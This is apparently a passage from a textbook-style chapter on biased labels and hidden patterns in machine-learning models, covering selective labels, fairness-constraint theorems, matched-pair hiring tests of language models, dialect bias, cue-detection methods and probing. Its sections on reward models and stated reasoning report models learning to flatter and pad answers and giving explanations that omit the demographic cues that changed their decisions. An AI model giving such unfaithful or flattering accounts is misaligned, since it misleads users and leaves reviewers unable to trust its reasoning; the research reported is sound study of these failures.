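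Most people who cite this case blame prejudice in the old hiring data, but Isley and colleagues point out another possible cause. If the inputs leave out something that matters for the job and is more common in one sex, a model can use signs of sex as a substitute for it, even when its labels are fair. They saw this in their own admissions data. A model trained on the unaltered scores rated an application 0.64 points lower (margin of error 0.56) when they changed the names, pronouns and other cues to present the applicant as a man. The scores showed no significant gap between men and women once the researchers controlled for the 396 relevant features. Dastin does not specify what label Amazon's models learned to predict, so that account cannot settle which explanation is right. A biased model is a reason to examine the labels, but it does not prove that they are at fault.

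Faulty labels can do a lot of damage. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in several datasets and trained models on the result. This lowered the group's true positive rate and harmed equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's presence in the data did. Even weak label bias could have a sizeable effect. Collecting more cases may therefore do less to reduce a disparity than correcting the labels would.

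### Outcomes seen only for people who were selected

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. A court learns whether a defendant commits an offence while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call these recorded outcomes selective labels. Every label may be accurate, but past decisions determined who has one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

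*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that evaluating a model on the available data measures its error only among people whom earlier decision-makers selected. A lender that wants to use the model on all applicants therefore does not know how well it works on those whom earlier decision-makers would have rejected.

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group, and 54 of them repay. It approves 90 of 100 from another group, and 81 repay. The recorded repayment rate is 90 per cent in both groups, but the true rate depends on how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. For the first group, it is 54 per cent if none would have and 94 per cent if all would have. For the second group, the range is 81 to 91 per cent. The records therefore do not show which group has the higher true rate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set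 of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that without further assumptions such data do not determine a model's average error, or any disparity measured against true outcomes.

Lenders traditionally use a remedy called reject inference, in which they train a model on approved applicants, use it to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, and add those estimates to the data. This assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same inputs. That assumption would be false if, for example, a loan officer turned people down because of something said at an interview that was not recorded in the data.

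*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selective samples often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. One such correction gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble rejected ones. It fails when loan officers always reject a certain kind of applicant, because the data then contain no approved applicants of that kind.

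### When a fairness constraint can repair the labels

Constraining a model normally lowers its accuracy on the training data, but if those data are biased, the constrained model can be better. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best possible classifier, even though the developer can check equal opportunity only against the biased labels.

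Suppose that in the hiring example the raters missed 40 of the 60 good applicants in group 1 instead of 20, and did so at random, so that the inputs contain no clue to which ones they missed. A model can't distinguish between these 60 applicants, and only 20 of them have a positive label. A model trained in the ordinary way will reject all 60, because that makes 20 errors against the recorded labels and approving them all would make 40.

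Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects every recorded positive in group 1 must also reject every one in group 0, which raises its errors on the records to 80. The right model approves all 120 good applicants and makes only 40 errors, which is now the lowest total. It also satisfies the constraint, because the 20 people the raters recognised are a fair sample of the 60, so the true positive rate measured on them matches the real one.

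In Blum and Stangl's general version, people can be missing from the data as well as mislabelled. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and let η be the share of true labels that even the best classifier gets wrong. A truly positive member of that group stays in the data with probability β₊ and a truly negative one with probability β₋. Raters then record a remaining positive as negative with probability ν. The method works if

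(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition keeps the trained model from rejecting everyone, and the second keeps it from approving everyone. Both hold if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population, η is below a quarter, and the raters recognize at least some of the group's positives.

The first condition can fail when the disadvantaged group is large. If group 1 had 400 people instead of 100, with the same rates as before, approving all the good applicants would make 160 errors on the records and rejecting everybody would make 140, so the model would reject everybody. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting, and extended the result to cases where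 the best classifier's error rate varies from person to person.

The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. Both groups must have the same base rate, so the theorem assumes world 2 and cannot be used to test whether we are in it. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they mention evidence that some alleged crimes are about equally common across groups with very different arrest rates. The best classifier must also have the same error rate in both groups, and the raters must miss people at random. If they are more likely to overlook graduates of women's colleges, the people they recognise are not a fair sample and the proof does not apply.

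Similar remedies can fail where equal opportunity works:

- **Equalized odds** rules out the right model in the example. Measured on the records, that model approves 40 of the 80 "negatives" in group 1 and none of the 40 in group 0, so its false positive rates look unequal.
- **Demographic parity** fails when people are missing. If half of group 1's good applicants never entered the data, the right model approves 30 of the remaining 70 people, or 43 per cent, against 60 per cent in group 0. Blum and Stangl write that it has similar limitations when raters mislabel people. But if mislabelling is the only fault, the right model approves 60 people in each group and does satisfy demographic parity. Sharma and Deshpande give separate conditions under which that constraint succeeds.
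- **Reweighting**, which gives the disadvantaged group's positive cases more weight until its base rate matches the other group's, can correct either fault alone but not always both together. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly good, two thirds of group 1's negatives are missing and raters have mislabelled half its positives. A quarter of its records are still positive, so reweighting finds nothing to correct.

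### Human ratings as labels

A reward model's labels are people's choices between two answers. A rater with a mistaken opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and one without time to check a long answer may take its length as a sign of care. When two answers are equally good, a forced choice can record only a difference in style, which is one argument for training on ties. A reward model that learns from such choices will give higher scores to agreement and length, and a language model trained to maximize those scores will learn to flatter users and pad its answers.

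The evidence suggests that the raters are only part of the cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that preference models tended to give higher scores to answers with features such as flattery and padding, while people tended to give them slightly lower scores. Longer answers in the training data may tend to contain more useful material, so length helps to predict people's choices even though they dislike padding. In that case the labels are sound and length is a proxy for quality, much as a postcode is a proxy for race.

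*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of answers, which Anthropic had published with a record of the answer people chose in each. The model scored the chosen answer higher in 57 per cent of pairs before training and 74 per cent after. In the other 26 per cent, the trained model scored the rejected answer higher.

The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs where the reward model agreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters 86 per cent of the time. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them 34 per cent of the time. The lower figure could mean that the raters made mistakes that both models avoided, or that the two models share preferences that the raters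 do not have. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy entries in the data.

The results on style are mixed as well. Other things being equal, eloquence added 1.40 points to an answer's score before training and 0.81 afterwards, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Training on the raters' choices thus made the model give less weight to eloquence and more to substance, but eloquence still raised scores. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone also often made the model's disagreements with the raters worse.

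Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, mention earlier studies in which models trained on preferences learned only to write longer answers. In their own experiments, they trained Llama models of three sizes on data with irrelevant cues, planting each cue in either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. One cue was a date that appeared in the preferred answers to questions about a document but not in the rejected ones, although dates had nothing to do with whether an answer was right.

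The damage depended on the task and the training method. On several document tasks, models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers were right about 30 to 34 per cent of the time, while models trained only to imitate the preferred answers were right 40 to 48 per cent of the time. In arithmetic, the models trained on pairs did better, and adding more planted cues barely affected their accuracy. One of the clearest failures occurred when the preferred response in most of the training examples was "no answer". A useless regularity in the labels can therefore do serious harm, but a developer has to test whether it has done so.

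### Checking the labels in practice

Developers can check any model's labels by comparing its scores with another measure of what the labels are meant to represent, if they can find one. Obermeyer and colleagues grouped patients by score and compared the health of Black and white patients within each group. The second measure should not share the label's likely faults. Recorded diagnoses also depend on how often a patient sees a doctor, so the researchers looked at blood pressure and laboratory results too. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories that count workers' errors as a measure of quality. A factory with stricter inspection will record more errors even if its work is no worse. A second count by the same inspectors would repeat the distortion, but a count of customers' returns might not.

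To check the labels in the hiring example, a developer could randomly draw 30 people whom the raters rejected from each group and have new assessors judge them without seeing the first verdicts. In world 1, the new assessors should overturn none of the rejections. In world 2, they should overturn about 10 of the 30 in group 1 and none in group 0. Real assessors wrongly accept some people and wrongly reject others, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the total number of overturned rejections.

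Hiding group membership from the new assessors helps, but it is difficult. After Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar cues from the applications, a model shown one application from a man and one from a woman could still identify which was which about 81 per cent of the time. A language model can relabel far more cases than people can, and it makes sense to send back to people the pairs on which it and the reward model both differ from the rater. Its labels should not be final, since it may have learned its standards from similar ratings.

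**Comparing raters can help fill in missing outcomes.** If a lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random, each officer sees a similar mix of people, and differences in their decisions come from the officers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences to fill in missing outcomes, since an applicant whom one officer rejects might have got a loan from another. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of 100 applicants, of whom 54 repay, and a lenient one approves 80 of another 100, of whom 68 repay. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 20 approvals account for 14 repayments, an estimated repayment rate of 70 per cent for applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve. This comparison gives no information about the other 20 in each 100, whom both officers would reject.

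When the officers all agree, there is no such difference to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using consistent expert decisions to fill in the missing labels. This is reasonable if the experts agree because the cases are clear, but officers who share a prejudice will also agree. If they all reject the same kind of applicant, the lender has to lend to some of those applicants to find out whether they would repay.

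## Finding which patterns a model uses

Once the labels are sound, a developer has to find out what the model has learned from them. A model may not use a pattern that appears in its training data. In MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" are more common in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this alone does not show whether a model trained on the pairs relies on such words.

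### Error rates by subgroup

The simplest check is to split the test cases by group and by label and calculate the accuracy for each combination. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for BERT, an older language model they trained to recognise toxic online comments. The comments came with tags for eight identities, such as Muslim, Black and female, which gives 16 combinations of identity and label. BERT classified 92.6 per cent of all comments correctly, but only 59.0 per cent of those in the worst combination.

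This kind of table shows where the errors are but not why they occur. Low accuracy on harmless comments that mention Muslims could mean that the model treats the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity. It could also mean that those comments are harder to judge, perhaps because they quote insults, or that the raters labelled them inconsistently. Different base rates can also make error rates differ, as Chouldechova's equation shows.

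Accuracy is hard to measure precisely in small groups. With 100 comments in a combination, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the lowest of 16 figures is likely to be low partly by chance. The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group, which many datasets do not record.

### Matched-pair tests

A matched-pair test changes only the cue to group membership, such as the applicant's name, so the comparison isn't affected if one group's cases are harder.

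For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers reveal an effect. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 résumés, each with a man's name and with a woman's name. The model invites only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 30, and treats both the same in the other 910. The gap in interview rates is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. Some disagreement in both directions is normal, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If the name had no effect, though, the 90 disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

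z = (60 − 30)/√(60 + 30) ≈ 3.2

A split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 500 tests.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran tests of this kind on hiring. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, added names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

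With simple prompts, the four open-weight models Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less, consistent with earlier studies that found such instructions effective. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

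The effect of a given detail was hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10 per cent. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description of its culture left gaps of a similar size.

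### A salary gap in the other direction

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions: a man's and a woman's for each of six groups (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). All twelve had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in the name and honorific (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.), the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic".

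Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. They estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In all ten combinations of model and role, the mean salary estimate was higher for the male versions. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or from 0.98 to 2.82 per cent of the women's average, and stayed positive in all 48 analyses of the data. The senior role did not consistently narrow the gap.

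The names and the descriptive wording changed together in this comparison, so it could not show which of them the models used. Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés, in Black and white versions only, and crossed the two cues, pairing some men's names with the wording written for women and some women's names with the wording written for men. They ran four of the models because GPT-3.5 had been retired by then. The table shows how much each male cue raised the salary estimate in the recruiter role.

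| | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a statistically detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest. In the senior role, the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect only for Llama.

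An employer who hid the names would therefore remove only part of the gap. The rest comes from wording that an employer might consider relevant to the job, such as "business leader", which described the applicant in some of the male versions. People also apply such wording unequally. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women as warmer and men as more assertive.

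The other two outputs gave a different impression. The top job on the list was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. The recommendations used more words about warmth for women and more about assertiveness for men, but most of these words came from the résumés. A tester who looked only at the job lists would have reported a small difference.

### Why the directions differ

Keita and colleagues suggest that their result need not conflict with that of Karvonen and Marks, because an interview decision and a salary estimate are different outputs. They did not test this explanation, but an experiment on older models supports it. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 résumés to seven models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. The models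 were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But for the same résumés, all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average, so the direction of the gap depended on the question.

The cues also differed. Karvonen and Marks mostly changed names, while Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptive wording. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because a male name, honorific and pronouns alone raised the salary estimate in three of the four models.

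Context may also matter. Karvonen and Marks warned their models against discrimination and, in many tests, described an employer, while Keita and colleagues named no employer or vacancy. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer.

The two main studies also used largely different models, but this difference probably doesn't explain the direction of the interview results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) ran automated matched-pair tests on seven models, using the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks as well as loan and university applications. The paper singled out effects that the models seldom cited in their written reasoning. Among these, every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured the minority group. The hiring gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points. All the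 decisions were yes-or-no, so the tests don't show what pay the same models would have offered.

A tester should therefore not conclude from any of these studies that language models in general favour men or women. An employer who used one model to choose interviewees and then to suggest salaries might favour women at one stage and underpay them at the next, and a combined score could hide both. Employers should test each output they will rely on, using the real prompt, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

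### Dialect as a cue

People also reveal their background through the way they write. Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known study of this in 2024. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, but judged the writer negatively when the only cue was a text in African American English. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback. The dialect also led models to suggest less prestigious jobs, according to Keita and colleagues. A test that names the group can therefore miss a pattern that indirect cues would reveal.

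Later work has found similar bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) measured which stereotypical traits models associated with tweets that had the same intended meaning in Standard American English and African American English. The bias was stronger when a model saw both tweets together than when it judged them one at a time, and it also grew when the prompt named the dialects. Naming race had a different effect in the earlier study, so an explicit label does not always make a model more careful. *Dialect vs Demographics* also cites evidence that reward models are on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English, which could pass the problem on to the language models they help to train.

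### How bias tests mislead

A changed cue can carry more information than the tester intends. Keita and colleagues note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, so a model may respond to social class when the tester means to measure race. They gave each group hundreds of names, which keeps a few unusual names from determining the result but does not help if one group's names as a whole suggest a different class. The honorific "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is married. Replacing "Ms." with "Mrs." changed the salary gap by about $500 for GPT-3.5 but did not change it significantly for the other models.

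Colleges raise the same difficulty because they can signal prestige as well as race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The researchers had chosen colleges of similar standing in the same cities, but they accept that prestige may still have played a part. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap shrank when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other data.

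A model may also fail to detect a cue. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in each full application, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified the white versions only 8 per cent of the time, mostly answering that the group could not be determined. Comparing Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing applications with a clear group signal to applications with none.

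Random variation can also look like bias. When GPT-4o-mini acted as a recruiter, the top five jobs it suggested for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of only 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. In a smaller check on eight résumés, Keita and colleagues gave the model the same prompt twice, and the overlap was only 0.52, about the same as the 0.53 overlap between men's and women's lists for those résumés. The low figure therefore reflects how much the lists vary anyway, and a tester needs to run the same prompt twice before interpreting any difference.

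Tests on photographs have a more serious problem, because the tester usually compares pictures of different people in different places. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four collections of photographs that researchers use to measure gender bias. They trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture. It was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A classifier given only the background, with the person blacked out, was right 58 to 66 per cent of the time.

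The team then altered the photographs without changing the people. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20 per cent on average. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 per cent on one of the collections. These are relative changes, so a low initial score can make them look large. But changing the brightness, which is only weakly related to gender, usually changed the scores by less than 10 per cent. Much of what these collections measure may therefore be the models' reaction to things like kitchens or sports equipment. Hirota and colleagues think it is infeasible to build a collection without such features, and recommend publishing each bias score alongside its sensitivity to these changes.

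### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

A matched-pair test requires the tester to know which cue to change. Ravuru and Srivastava developed UNMASK, which searches for cues and then tests whether a model uses them. They applied it to MNLI, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*".
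2. **Check the data.** The programs run on all 5,000 examples. A cue stays in if it goes together with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part. On MNLI, this and the removal of duplicates cut 625 suggestions to ten.
3. **Screen the model.** For each cue, UNMASK selects the examples in which the cue is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. It compares the model's predictions there with its predictions where the cue is absent.
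4. **Edit the cue out.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and UNMASK measures how the prediction changes.

The third step works because the usual test cases cannot separate two kinds of model. If a pair contains "never" and is a contradiction, a model that understands the sentences and a model that merely spots the word will both answer "contradiction". They differ when "never" appears in a pair that is not a contradiction. Writing k for the label that usually goes with the cue, the screening rate is

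r = P(Ŷ = k | cue present, Y ≠ k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is tested on 2,000 sentence pairs that are not contradictions, half of which contain a negation. It wrongly labels as contradictions 120 of the 1,000 pairs with a negation and 50 of the 1,000 without. The error rates are 12 and 5 per cent, and a standard test for two proportions gives z ≈ 5.6, so the difference is not due to chance. This screen therefore flags the model as likely to be using negation as a cue for contradiction.

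Screening cannot prove that the cue caused the errors. Sentences with negations may be harder to understand for other reasons, and then the model would make more mistakes on them even if it ignored the word "never". The fourth step addresses this with a matched pair. GPT-4o writes the edited version, a program confirms that the cue has gone, and a different language model checks that the correct answer has not changed. If p is the model's probability for label k, UNMASK calculates

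Δp = p(edited) − p(original)

and counts the cue as used if the average Δp is clearly below zero.

On MNLI, all ten cues passed the screening for both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so a developer who stopped at the screening would have attributed four unconfirmed patterns to RoBERTa. Removing words that the two sentences shared had the largest effects, lowering the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

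The cue most strongly linked to its label in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the edit test on both models, but the estimated drop of 7.4 points was similar to that for ordinary negation. The cue occurs in only 1 per cent of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect.

On the toxic comments, the edits confirmed that both models used all ten cues. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 48 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by about 66. A toxicity filter should react to insults, so showing that a model uses a pattern does not show that the pattern is harmful. Each figure is an upper limit for its cue, because the edits often removed several cues at once.

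UNMASK also misses some patterns, because it can find only those that fit into a short program, which excludes most differences of topic or style. In film reviews, it found that words such as "superb" predicted the label, but editing them out had almost no effect on BERT. This does not mean that BERT ignores such words, because the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, and the model could still infer it from the remaining words.

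### Probing the representation

The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. A developer with access to the model's internal representation Z can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from Z, such as the writer's sex. Elle's dialect classifier was a probe.

As with Elle's classifier, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can be highly accurate on properties a model does not need for its task.

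A probe can also read group membership from a representation because the useful information is related to it. In the toy lending data, the measurement u is the lender's only evidence about the individual, but a representation that contained only u would still let a probe guess the applicant's group correctly 64 per cent of the time. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about medical images in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. If a disease is more common in one group, a model that represents only the disease will still reveal something about the group. They conclude that being able to read the group from a representation does not by itself explain unfair results.

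An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because a more powerful probe might find it. *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that reduces the information about a protected attribute in part of a representation. On the COMPAS data, a linear probe of that part did no better than guessing, but a small neural network could still recover the attribute.

To find out whether a model uses the information, the developer has to change that information and watch the output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021. They deleted the directions in the representation that revealed a property and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any deletion can do some damage. They found no correlation between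 a probe's accuracy and how much the property mattered to the task.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what a probe could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects with ones from another image changed the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

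Even when a part of a model does affect the output, it can be hard to interpret. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which the doctors are all men and no other men appear. One neuron, a single number inside the model, makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would be a stereotype, or for "male", which would be correct grammar when the text says the person is a man. The developer cannot tell which from the training data and needs sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs, for the same reason that UNMASK looks for examples where the cue and the label disagree.

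### Reading the model's stated reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but a reviewer who checks it for signs of discrimination may find none even when race or gender affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined models' explanations in the tests where decisions differed significantly by race or gender. They searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned either. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, changed its decision when they changed the demographic cue. None of the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

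Arcuschin and colleagues combined this check with their matched-pair tests. A language model proposes features that might affect a decision and writes versions of each application with more and less of the feature. Their program then applies McNemar's test and counts how often the reasoning cites the feature in the pairs where the decision changed. They report an effect as unmentioned if the reasoning cites the feature in at most 30 per cent of those pairs.

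In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem when explaining the rejection, but as outweighed by a good credit record when explaining the approval. Either explanation would have looked sensible to a reviewer who saw only that one.

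A model may also mention a personal characteristic that did not affect its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In some loan decisions, Grok noted a person's background and called it irrelevant. Neither mentioning the background nor leaving it out proves whether it affected the decision. Asking a model for its reasoning also does not reliably change what happens inside it. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), most probes could use a model's internal numbers to predict whether it would choose a stereotyped answer, with or without written reasoning.

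Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise certain features, and it detected 85 per cent of these planted biases. The method can find only features that the proposing model generates, but it found some that earlier studies had not looked for, including a preference for formal writing in loan applications. In hiring, the model QwQ-32B invited candidates 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed that they spoke Spanish, although the job descriptions did not mention languages. An employer might see Spanish as a useful skill, but a follow-up test suggested that the preference was partly about ethnicity or culture. The researchers leave users to decide which detected patterns are a problem.

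## Deciding whether a pattern is harmful

Showing that a model uses a pattern does not settle whether it should. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, studied how researchers make this judgement. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, drew 200 at random from the 713 they found, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 frequently cited works. In these 65 papers, "spurious" usually did not have its statistical sense of "not causal". Researchers instead objected to patterns on four grounds, which Bell and Wang call relevance (the pattern was irrelevant to the task), generalizability (it would not hold in new data), human-likeness (a person would not use it) and harmfulness (it did harm).

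Sometimes a pattern is harmful by all four criteria. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from a metal token on the X-ray uses something irrelevant to the disease, fails at other hospitals, does what no doctor would do, and could hurt patients.

Each ground also depends on an earlier choice. Relevance depends on how the developer has defined the task. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a picture of someone holding up a fish is labelled "tench". Only the fish is relevant, because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler". Generalizability depends on which new data matter, since no pattern holds in every conceivable dataset, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify this. Human-likeness assumes that we know how people perceive things, but most psychological research has used participants from rich Western societies. A developer may also want a model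 that avoids human prejudices. Harmfulness depends on which harms the developer decides to avoid.

### Stable patterns can do harm

The grounds for calling a pattern harmful often conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Moonlight does not cause tides, so its relation to the tidal range is spurious in the statistician's sense. But the phase of the moon drives both, so a model could predict tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night without making anyone worse off. The relation is a curve, because tides are large at both the new moon and the full moon, but a model can learn that too.

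Online abuse is the opposite case. Much of it targets minority groups, so words such as "gay" really are more common in abusive comments, and will probably remain so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of comments containing a certain identity term are abusive, compared with 10 per cent of other comments, and that rough language doubles the odds of abuse in both groups. A comment with rough language then has an 18 per cent probability of being abusive without the term and 57 per cent with it, so a filter that removes anything above 50 per cent deletes it only if it contains the term. The probabilities are correct, but members of the group are the people most likely to use the term innocently, so they lose harmless comments that would have stayed up without it. Bell and Wang cite research showing that such filters often classify neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

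Most of the cases in the table come from Bell and Wang, though they do not arrange them this way.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to hold in new data** | Night brightness and tides | Identity terms and abuse; women and nursing, men and running companies, in a program that generates pictures |
| **Likely to fail in new data** | Grass and cows, in a program that sorts holiday photographs; blond hair and women in CelebA | Metal tokens and pneumonia |

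CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities in which 95 per cent of the blond people are women. Models trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as a clue. Researchers often treat this as a standard example of a spurious correlation because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think it unlikely to do significant harm. The clue would mislead a model wherever blond men are more common than in CelebA.

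Testing on new data exposes the patterns in the bottom row, and a developer who wants an accurate model already has a reason to remove them. Wanting accuracy doesn't give the developer a reason to remove the harmful patterns in the top row. For example, most nurses are women, so a program that draws every nurse as a woman reflects a real pattern but also reinforces a stereotype. The developer has to choose whether the pictures should show occupations as they are or as they might become.

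A pattern's place in the table also depends on its use. If a platform used identity terms to decide which conversations a human moderator should read first, the same statistics might protect the people the automatic filter silences. The association between grass and cows would move to the right-hand column if the program controlled a vehicle on a country road.

### Tracing the paths from group to decision

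The table sorts patterns by their effects. Another approach is to ask how the protected attribute influences a decision, and whether each route is acceptable. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments.

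| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, yet women's overall admission rate was much lower. More than half the men, but only 7 per cent of the women, applied to departments A and B, which accepted most applicants.

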